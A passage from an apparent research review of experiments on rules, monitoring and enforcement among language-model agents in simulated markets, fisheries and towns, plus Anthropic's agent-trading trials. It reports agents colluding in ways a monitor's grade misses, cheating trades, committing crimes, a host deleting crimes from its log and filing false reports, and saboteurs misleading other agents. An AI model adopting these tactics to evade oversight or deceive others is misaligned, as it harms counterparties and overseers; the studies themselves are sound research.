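| Arrangement | Each firm makes | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 cheap, 27 dear | 63 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Market division | 60 cheap | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Equal restriction | 30 cheap, 30 dear | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, both firms hold back output equally. Customers pay as much as they would under market division, and the firms still earn more than they would by competing, but the grade shows no evidence of collusion. The monitor might detect this, because it also checks for firms whose output stays too similar for too long, but the grade would not change even if it did.

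Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices or total output that could show whether customers benefited. Total profits were 16% lower with enforcement than without rules, but the fines came out of those profits, so the drop doesn't show how much competition increased. The researchers used pilot runs to choose the fines and other settings, partly for how well they reduced severe market division. They then fixed the settings and collected new data, which makes a chance result less likely but wouldn't correct any flaw in how they measured market division.

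It is also unclear how much the fines mattered. Unlike the written ban, the enforced regime both fined firms and gave them a new notice each round, with a verdict on their conduct and advice on what to change. Testing the notices without fines would have separated the two effects. The experiment is good evidence that monitoring with consequences changes the monitored conduct and that a ban in a prompt is unreliable, but weak evidence that the enforced rules protected customers.

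### A commons without enforceable rules

Firms that restrict output harm their customers, but users of a fishery have to restrict their catch to keep it alive. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could do this without an authority. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Starting from a full lake, each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses. Two other versions applied the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

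The researchers ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource from collapsing for a full year in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most of the others failed in every run, many within the first month. All of these models are now old, so the collapses are mainly of historical interest.

The experiments that varied the conditions remain useful. Without the monthly discussion, agents overused the resource more. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the others talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no means of stopping it, such as the fines that Ostrom's fishers and farmers could impose.

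Agents did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the added prompt, which includes the amount the group can take without shrinking the resource and a warning that taking more will leave less next month. Because the agents received this calculated limit along with the moral idea, either could explain the improvement.

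### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in the fishery make binding rules. After each catch, they could propose a law, written as a short computer program, to limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation and showed the agents its effects. A law that won a majority vote applied in every later round until the agents changed it.

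Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings can't provide them. Rehm tested three lakes, the first of which could supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the five agents needed. The second declined until it could supply only 32.5, and the third until it could supply 28, enough for four agents. Eight models played each version five times with the power to make laws and five times without it. A run counted as a success if the community lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, though it could expel members.

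| Lake | No laws | Agents make laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement in the plentiful lake is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.035, which rose to 0.21 after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the other lakes, self-government made little or no difference to success.

The agents proposed useful laws but voted most of them down. Limits on catches made up nearly half of all proposals, and about a third of these passed. Laws that would expel an agent named in the software's preview were also common, but only 1.6% passed. Allowing one agent to enact laws without a vote raised the success rate in the poorest lake only to 15%. Extended reasoning and a treasury of 100 units each raised it to 27.5%. All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions, whereas ten of the eleven successful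 communities with a treasury kept all five members because they voted to share out the reserve.

Rehm then took one expulsion law and varied the preview that voters saw. When the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, 8.3% voted for the law. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody, 54.7% did. Most voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a sentence in the prompt required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when the prompt stated that the expelled agent would not survive.

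### Fixed and revisable rules

Neither Rehm nor Chupilkin directly compared fixed rules with revisable ones. Rehm's comparison groups had no laws, and Chupilkin's traders could not change theirs. But a fixed catch limit could have sustained the fishery's plentiful lake. If an operator limited every agent to 10 units a round, the agents would leave at least 50 units, which would double to 100, and each agent could still catch the 7 it needs. If the software enforced the limit, every community whose agents took enough to eat would survive, compared with 75% of those that wrote their own laws.

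The same limit would destroy a shrinking lake. If the lake holds 65 units and the agents take 50, the remaining 15 grow back only to 30, and the agents can empty it in the next round. A fixed formula that lets the agents take half the fish and requires them to divide the catch equally keeps the lake full at any size. In the shrinking lake, each agent eventually gets 6.5 units and needs savings from better years to make up the shortfall. A fixed rule can therefore respond to changing conditions, as long as its author knows which conditions may change.

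The formula fails in the third lake, where each of the five agents would eventually get 5.6 units and all would go short. Someone then has to decide who gives up what, and Rehm's agents were bad at deciding this during the crisis. They were far more willing to accept an expulsion law before they knew whom it would affect. This is a reason to settle how shortages will be handled before agents join, but agents may then approve a harsh rule only because they don't know whom it will harm. The results with the treasury suggest a milder rule, under which everyone contributes to a reserve in good years.

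Chupilkin's results suggest a different reason to revise rules. The call market was the best format for three of the models, but Claude Sonnet did better in the double auction. An operator whose customers switch to a new model may therefore need a new trading rule, even if the customers' goals and budgets stay the same. The operator can make this kind of revision without a vote by the traders. It can test the new model under several rules, announce a change in advance and leave existing deals alone.

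Even when agents can revise their rules, some rules also need to stay fixed. Rehm's agents could change catch limits but not the voting procedure, and the software rejected laws that created money from nothing. Creating money this way had ruined cooperation in Baum and Durdanovic's economies. A majority could still have voted to take a minority's savings, because Rehm's software checked only that the total amount of money stayed the same. An operator who wants to protect property from the majority has to make that protection a fixed rule.

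In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) studied a core of this kind in a simulated mining settlement, where a permanent ledger accepts an action only if it is possible in the current state of the world, whoever attempts it. The researchers replaced the settlement's scripted inhabitants with agents based on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. These agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a task, and none was false, so the claims didn't test whether the ledger would reject a lie. In a harder test, scripted inhabitants that believed a planted falsehood made 5,455 invalid attempts, and the ledger refused every one. The inhabitants still wasted about 900 actions per run, because blocking invalid actions doesn't make agents choose useful ones. Marsden and colleagues also note that they didn't test a capable agent searching for a way around the rules.

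## Experiments on courts, sanctions and prevention with language-model agents

In most of the simulated markets described so far, agents could not cheat because software completed every trade they agreed on. In other settings, an agent can often take the goods and give nothing in return, so the operator has to decide how to enforce the rules. The operator can have a third party carry out trades, attach penalties to contracts, let agents punish each other, set up a court, or use software to block forbidden actions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested these methods on language-model agents that could cheat.

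### A market in which agents can keep the goods

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market with 18 agents and three goods. Each agent can produce only one of the goods. It loses 1 for every unit it produces and gains 3 for every unit of the other two goods it consumes. The agents have no money, so they barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. In an honest one-for-one swap, each side gains 2. A cheat gains 3, because it keeps the unit it owed, and its victim loses 1.

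Ng and Shen ran the agents on DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, and prompted them to care only about their own utility. Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, exchange messages and look up its past dealings with every partner. The market lasted 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four programmed cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, when cheats made up almost half the population.

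They ran the market once with no mechanism beyond talk and memory, and once with each of seven additions:

- Mediation. A mediator is a third party that carries out a trade for both sides, so that neither can hold back its goods. The agents voted on the mediator's rules at the start. After that, they could hand over any trade for free.
- Contracts. Two agents could sign a contract to deliver goods, and an agent that broke it paid the other 6.
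- Costly sanctions. Any agent could anonymously spend 1 to make another lose 3, and everyone saw that a sanction had happened.
- A court. A victim paid 1 to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against a public ledger of trades. A guilty agent lost 5 and the victim received 3. An unfounded complaint cost the filer another 2.
- A regulator like the one in the Cournot experiment, which here looked for frequent cheating.
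- Public reputation scores.
- Free choice of partners. Agents could cut their links to cheats and ask for new ones.

The table gives the average utility of an honest agent.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
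| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

When mediation was available, agents used a mediator for 57.8% of their trades. None of the remaining direct trades between honest agents ended in cheating. Ng and Shen think having the option of mediation discouraged cheating, but they give no cheating rate for the market without a mechanism, where honest agents may also have rarely cheated.

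Each mechanism was also run only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. When Ng and Shen later replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs driven by a language model, the first version of these saboteurs left honest agents 14% better off than before. They suggest that the saboteurs gave the others more chances to trade, but random variation could produce the same result. The 15% gap between mediation and free choice of partners is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other. The 29% lead over no mechanism is more convincing, as are the poor results of the court and the sanctions.

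### Enforcement that cost more than the cheating

Even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived, honest agents earned 35% less with the court than with no mechanism, and 41% less with sanctions. Ng and Shen say the court failed because its fees kept victims from complaining, and that sanctions failed because of free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others. Neither explanation is sufficient, because a court that nobody uses or sanctions that nobody imposes should leave the market about as well off as having no mechanism.

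One possible reason is that agents overused these powers. A sanction destroys 4 units of utility, 1 from the agent that imposes it and 3 from its target. A successful complaint gives the victim 2 and takes 5 from the offender, for a net loss of 3. These losses are worthwhile only if they prevent enough cheating later. A single dishonest swap loses only 2 compared with an honest one, since the cheat gains 3 and the victim loses 1, while an honest swap creates 4 in total. Ng and Shen don't report the number of complaints or sanctions, so this is a guess. Agents may also have traded less because they feared false accusations.

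Mediation, a voluntary form of prevention, avoids these drawbacks because it leaves nothing to punish. Honest agents lose nothing by using it, since they give up only the chance to cheat.

### Why contracts worked in one experiment and failed in another

The agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without a mechanism. Contracts should have worked too, because the penalty of 6 was much larger than the gain of 1 from cheating in a one-for-one swap. The agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21.3%. The programmed cheats presumably committed some of these breaches. Others may have come from agents that had promised goods they no longer held, since a fifth of all stored goods spoiled every round.

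If each fulfilled contract counts as one trade, agents made fewer than 100 trades without a contract, although they were still allowed to trade without one. The option of a contract seems to have displaced ordinary trade. Ng and Shen add that a contract took several steps, each giving an agent another chance to refuse, and that honest partners gained little from a guarantee they didn't need.

With contracts, trades fell by 78% but utility by only 7%, so the remaining trades must have been larger or less wasteful. Mediation also had fewer trades (8,330) than the market without a mechanism, but much higher utility. Contracts did slightly better than no mechanism in the last 50 rounds, when cheats were most common. They seem to have been a constant burden that was outweighed by their benefits once nearly half of the traders were dishonest.

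Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, reached a more favourable conclusion about contracts. They tested six language models in four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, at the others' expense. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 3. Without any mechanism, the models achieved an average of only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation across the four games.

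With contracts, this rose to 80%. Each player first proposed a contract that set payments between players based on their actions. The players then voted to select one proposal, which took effect if all of them accepted it. Suppose the contract makes any player who defects pay the other player 2. If its partner cooperates, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If its partner defects, it earns 2 by cooperating, all from the partner's payment, and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better in either case.

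Mediation achieved 70%. A good mediator in this game cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects on behalf of a player who uses it alone. The older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to hand over their decision even when that was clearly in their interest, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute the lead of contracts over mediation to these two models. When they simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more, cooperation under both mechanisms rose to almost 100%.

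Three differences can explain why contracts did so much better in *CoopEval*. Tewolde and colleagues' players met once and almost always defected without a contract, so contracts had a lot of room to increase cooperation. Ng and Shen's traders met the same neighbours repeatedly, remembered how each had behaved, and already traded a lot. A contract in *CoopEval* covered a whole game after one vote and one acceptance, whereas the traders had to propose and sign a new one for every deal. Finally, players in *CoopEval* could not evade the payments and could set them high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Ng and Shen's fixed penalty would not deter an agent that could keep seven or more units by breaking a large contract.

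An operator could therefore make contracts much easier to use by writing standard terms that every agent accepts on entry and that software applies to each trade. Even this may bring little benefit where agents deal with each other often and mostly behave well.

Reputation was a weak mechanism in both experiments. When Tewolde and colleagues gave players new partners in every round and showed them those partners' recent behaviour, the models achieved only 32% of the possible gain. When players also saw the history of their partners' own partners, the share fell to 23%. The models nearly always defected against partners that had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A clean record therefore brought little benefit, whereas in Milgrom and colleagues' model merchants stay honest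 because a clean record is valuable.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing a cheat protects everyone who might deal with it next, but only the punisher spends anything on it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would join a group that punishes and pay to punish. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. In a group of seven, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

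Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other group had no sanctions. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) |
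| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

OpenAI's o1 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. One explanation generated by o1-mini was that the other group could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The results for o3-mini are less clear. At medium reasoning effort, it always accepted sanctions and its contributions were never very small, but it gave only about half of what it could.

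All of these models are now old, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect whether or not they reason first. However, the prompts in that study told the models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, so some of the change may come from the instructions.

The models also imposed fewer punishments per reward than people did. People imposed 1.66, no model imposed more than 0.88, and GPT-4o punished almost nobody. Rewards may be enough for agents inclined to cooperate, but they take nothing away from a determined cheat. An operator who leaves enforcement to the agents should therefore not expect them to punish one.

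### Reading about a penalty

An operator can also impose penalties itself and announce them in advance. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how such announcements affect decisions. They gave a language model 10,000 profiles of imaginary people, with details such as age, income and religion. In each of three situations, the model chose between two legal actions and a crime. The crimes were stealing from a luxury shop, attacking someone with a bottle in a bar, and taking part in the sex trade where it is illegal.

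The prompt described the likely punishment at one of six levels, from none to extremely severe. Crime rose sharply when the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the warnings became stronger. In the results for one developed country with Qwen2.5-72B, crime reached zero at the fourth level, where serious consequences were likely.

This is evidence that language models respond to a description of a penalty. But each imaginary person made only one decision and never experienced a punishment, and the warnings combined the chance of getting caught with the severity of the consequences. The effect may also not transfer easily between models. When punishment wasn't mentioned, Qwen chose the bar attack in 0.25% of cases in that country, close to the real assault rate, while Llama 3.3 chose it in 12%. In a population that mixed the two, the same penalties would apply to agents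 with very different inclinations to offend.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a company and three workers over four months. When the law closed one way of exploiting the workers, the company looked for another. The workers were better off on average with an evolving legal system than with none, and worse off when filing a lawsuit took up working time. Results varied a lot between the six runs of each version, so the second difference could easily be chance.

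### A town with crime

A stronger test of penalties would let agents live with the consequences of their actions for longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated town for this purpose. Its inhabitants are language-model agents that need energy to survive. They have long-term memories, roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools (actions that the software offers them). At the town hall, agents can propose rules, share out resources or punish someone, and a proposal passes with 70% of the votes. They can file complaints only at the police station.

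Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of every inhabitant. Agents built on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in single-model towns, so a test on identical agents may not predict how they will act alongside other models.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the town with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was very violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence, and three agents survived in the mixed town. The agents that died appear to have run out of energy rather than been victims of crime. Complaints had no effect, so nothing in the town enforced the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore built a smaller version to find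 out what enforcement would change.

Their town had ten Grok agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. They chose Grok because its town had been the most violent. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. They ran four studies with 79 runs in total. All three researchers work on CoordX, the record-keeping system they tested, so they have an interest in its success. They reduced the room for bias by fixing their hypotheses before the main runs of each study, and later published the hypotheses, code and all results.

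### Refusing a crime or punishing it

CoordX records each action as an entry that the agent signs digitally, so that nobody can later deny or alter it. Software can check each entry against a list of permitted actions before the action takes effect. The first study compared towns with and without such a check. When the software blocked all four types of crime, agents attempted them 87 times in three runs and never succeeded. Signing actions without checking them made no clear difference.

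Prevention did not guarantee the town's survival. In one of the three runs without crime, seven agents died because they ran out of energy. Another version allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run of that version, agents that had used up their intimidations switched to punching, so a filter has to cover every substitute for the action it blocks.

The second study compared prevention with deterrence. Victims or witnesses could now report a crime, and the town punished the offender if the report was proven. Proof depended on witnesses in one version and came from the signed record in the other. Agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, so they reported few crimes. The third study let them report from anywhere. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table shows its crimes separately.

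| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Study 2, punishment with witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Study 2, punishment with signed record | 251 | 9 |
| Study 2, prevention | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, punishment with witnesses | 126 | 28 |
| Study 3, punishment with signed record | 107 | 11 |

In the second study, punishment seems to have deterred the nine agents other than Anchor. They committed fewer than half as many crimes when the town punished offenders, and fewer still when proof came from the record. Total crime was higher with punishment than without it only because Anchor committed more. These figures are rough because each version had only five runs, with large differences between them, but the pattern for the nine is the same in both studies.

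Anchor's prompt told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations, so its behaviour is not surprising. In the third study it received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it had been told to create. The study is good evidence that penalties don't deter an agent whose instructions give it a reason to welcome them, but it provides little evidence about offenders who want something that a fine can take away.

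Offenders often attacked the agents that had reported them, 61 times in the second study and 32 times in the third. Hyland-Wood and colleagues regard this as retaliation. Some of it probably was, but Anchor constantly attacked others in a town of ten, and the researchers don't compare these counts with how often the reporters would have been attacked anyway. An operator could keep reporters' names secret, although an offender can often guess who complained if only one other agent was present.

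### How certain the punishment was

In the third study, the town proved 36 of 39 reports (92%) when it used the signed record and 21 of 50 (42%) when it relied on witnesses. The study's design largely determined both figures, so they provide little evidence about how agents behave. With the record, every report of a real crime succeeded by design, and the three failed reports matched no crime. With witnesses, the software decided by chance, using the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, clear up similar crimes (48.6% for intimidation). The difference between 92% and 42% therefore reflects the advantage of a perfect record over those police clearance rates, and a well-kept central log would have had the same advantage.

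Better proof did not make crime unprofitable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an intimidation gained the offender 80 units of influence, which raised its wages, and that a proven report cost it 210. Agents reported about 33% of crimes. With certain proof, the expected cost was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69,

which is less than the gain of 80. With witnesses it was only about 34. By Becker's condition, neither version should have deterred an agent that weighed costs against benefits.

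The version with the record came close to making crime unprofitable, however. It would have done so if agents had reported more than 38% of offences, or if the penalty had exceeded about 242. With witnesses, the penalty would have had to exceed about 500. The researchers could have raised the penalty with a single change to the software, so their results don't show that a large enough penalty would fail to deter crime.

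The drop in crime among the nine other agents is harder to explain, because they could still gain from crime. They were probably reacting to their prompt, which stated that a reported crime was "always proven" in the version with the record, but only that it might be in the other. As in *Law in Silico*, the warning may have deterred crime more than the penalty itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, because each prompt described its system accurately. Changes to the reward for crime had no clear effect. When the researchers made influence worthless, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

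An operator can use this sensitivity to warnings by stating penalties clearly in the text agents read. But agents also read instructions from their own principals, which may tell them to take the risk.

### A host that cheats

In these three studies, one honest program checked the actions, kept the log and judged the reports. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let the one that included Anchor host the town. As long as the host was honest, its central system prevented all crime, as the shared record did.

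The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and had its agents file a false report every four hours. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints about such crimes, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 false reports, and each led to an innocent agent being punished.

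In the alternative design, each of the three organisations kept and checked its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if the other two organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's found the crime in their copies. With this design, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions in five runs.

Both results follow from the design. A judge set on convicting everyone can do so, and one dishonest organisation cannot outvote two honest ones when both have to agree. The study is useful for showing that a hosted platform can mistreat its users, much as the French crown mistreated the merchants at the Champagne fairs. It didn't test every way to cheat. The dishonest organisation never refused its rivals' legitimate actions, although a rule requiring everyone else's approval would have let it do so. Two organisations could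 also have conspired to convict the third's agents by both claiming to have found a crime.

The agents' reaction was not built in. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They hardly ever tried to retaliate, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the host organisation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the victims to stop filing useless complaints or to strike back. In *Law in Silico*, workers facing a corrupt court did file fewer lawsuits, about half as many as workers with an honest one. The Grok agents had only two days to learn, and agents running on a different model might have noticed sooner that the court was dishonest. But an operator can't count on agents to discover this, so the principals need a way to audit the court.

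### Harm that a filter cannot recognise

Prevention was easy in this town because each crime was a separate tool with a name such as "punch". The filter had to remove only four of the 39 tools, and honest agents had no use for those four. On a real server, honest work may need the same permissions as sabotage, as with the administrator rights in Anthropic's experiment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much useful work a filter would prevent. They also gave agents no way to attack the filter, which a capable agent might try.

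A filter also can't predict how a permitted message will affect the agents that read it. Agents in the town could still insult or mislead each other, or agree to act together against another agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure these harms. They cite theoretical arguments that no filter on meaning can be complete, partly because an attacker can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces.

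Such messages may do damage even under the best mechanism in Ng and Shen's market, where saboteurs sent them to honest agents. The most effective version described real trades that the recipients' partners had made, and added that these partners were saving their best offers for someone else. The recipients could check the trades but not the motive. Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, which could be chance in a single run, but trades among honest agents also fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived. The mediator could guarantee only trades that two agents handed over to it, so it could not help when agents no longer wanted to trade with each other.

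## Real trades by AI agents and the dispute rules now on offer

Few experiments have let language-model agents trade goods that people actually owned. Anthropic ran three with its own employees, which provide data on prices, satisfaction and mistakes but not on disputes. Companies have begun to offer rules for settling disputes between agents, but none has reported a decided case, so only the design of the rules can be judged.

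### A week of trading among colleagues

In the first experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude ran a small store in the company's San Francisco lunchroom and lost money over time. Employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Property rules did not protect it because it had agreed to these sales, but a minimum price that it could not change would have.

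Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents acted for both buyers and sellers. It ran for a week in December 2025 under these rules:

1. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The answers went into each agent's prompt.
2. Each person had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales.
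3. Software called on the agents at random in a channel of Slack, the office's messaging platform. An agent could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal.
4. Agents could not consult their principals, and the principals could not step in.
5. Afterwards, people met and handed over the goods.

The agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over 4,000 dollars in total. One agent bought the person it represented the same snowboard he already owned. The agents haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed format for offers.

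The market had clear owners, a rule for transfers and a written record. Anthropic mentions no court and no broken deals. This is only weak evidence that such markets can work without courts, because the traders were colleagues who would see each other again.

### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which run it was until they had completed a survey.

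The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | 2.68 dollars higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | 2.45 dollars lower | 0.015 |
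| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Together, the price effects imply that an item would cost about 5 dollars more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if a Haiku agent sold it to an Opus agent, a large difference in a market where the average price was 20.05 dollars. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for 65 dollars through an Opus agent and for 38 dollars through a Haiku agent. Anthropic cautions that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

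The people who lost out because of this hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. With so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could easily go undetected. The fairness ratings are better evidence, and they are easy to explain. Someone who sells a bike for 38 dollars sees a price both sides accepted and has no reason to think another agent would have got 65.

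Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help as much as using a better model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

### Agents that know little about their principals

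In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and their agents then pitched and haggled over the books on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal.

Given two of the ten books, the agents ranked them in the same order as their principals 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve.

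Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. Strategy-proof rules would not have helped, because even the agents' honest reports would have been partly wrong. A longer interview would help more, as would letting the principal approve a deal before it became final.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This makes the earlier finding more credible, since *Project Deal* had only two mixed runs. However, both experiments relied on Anthropic's staff and Claude agents.

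### Equal rules for unequal agents

Everyone in *Project Deal* had the same budget and the same right to refuse an offer. These rules protected people from deals worse than the limits they had given their agents, but left the two sides to negotiate how to share the gain from a trade, so the better negotiators got more of it. Trading programs likewise got more of the gain than people did in IBM's double auctions.

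The two price effects nearly cancel when both sides have Opus. Each person therefore has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, but if everyone does, prices end up roughly where they started. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agent markets could worsen inequality and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources.

An auction would have helped with some of the goods. Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for 65. When Haiku sold the ruby, it asked 40 and accepted 35 after a buyer haggled. In an ascending auction, competition among bidders would have set the price in both cases. But many second-hand goods attract only one buyer, and an auction with one bidder sells the item for very little unless the seller sets a reserve price. Choosing that price takes much the same judgment as haggling. An operator can also publish what similar goods have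 sold for, or give every participant the same model, as Anthropic did in the run that counted. Giving everyone the same model isn't possible where people bring their own agents.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Sellers outside an office need to know that an unfamiliar agent can pay and that its principal will honour the purchase. Several payment standards deal with this. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released one called x402 in 2025. It lets a website answer an agent's request with a price, which the agent can pay in a stablecoin, a digital token that usually represents one dollar. In September 2025 Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare announced a foundation to govern x402. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same month, has users sign digital "mandates" that state what their agents may buy.

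In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) described companies racing to build payment systems for AI agents, though agents were making few such payments. One of these companies was Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, Circle launched a set of tools in May 2026 that includes digital wallets with permissions and spending limits. It also planned to demonstrate in October a checkout that would record a buyer's signed approval before the agent pays.

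These tools can prevent some purchases, but they don't decide which of several buyers should get a scarce good. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) identifies allocation as the layer missing from agent commerce protocols. If fifty agents can all pay for the last compute slot, then under a payment standard alone, the first to pay gets it.

When an agent buys the wrong thing, its principal will often bear the loss under existing law. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use of a credit card. But the use is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A person who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop has probably given it authority. The principal would then have to pay for the second snowboard, unless the seller agreed to take it back.

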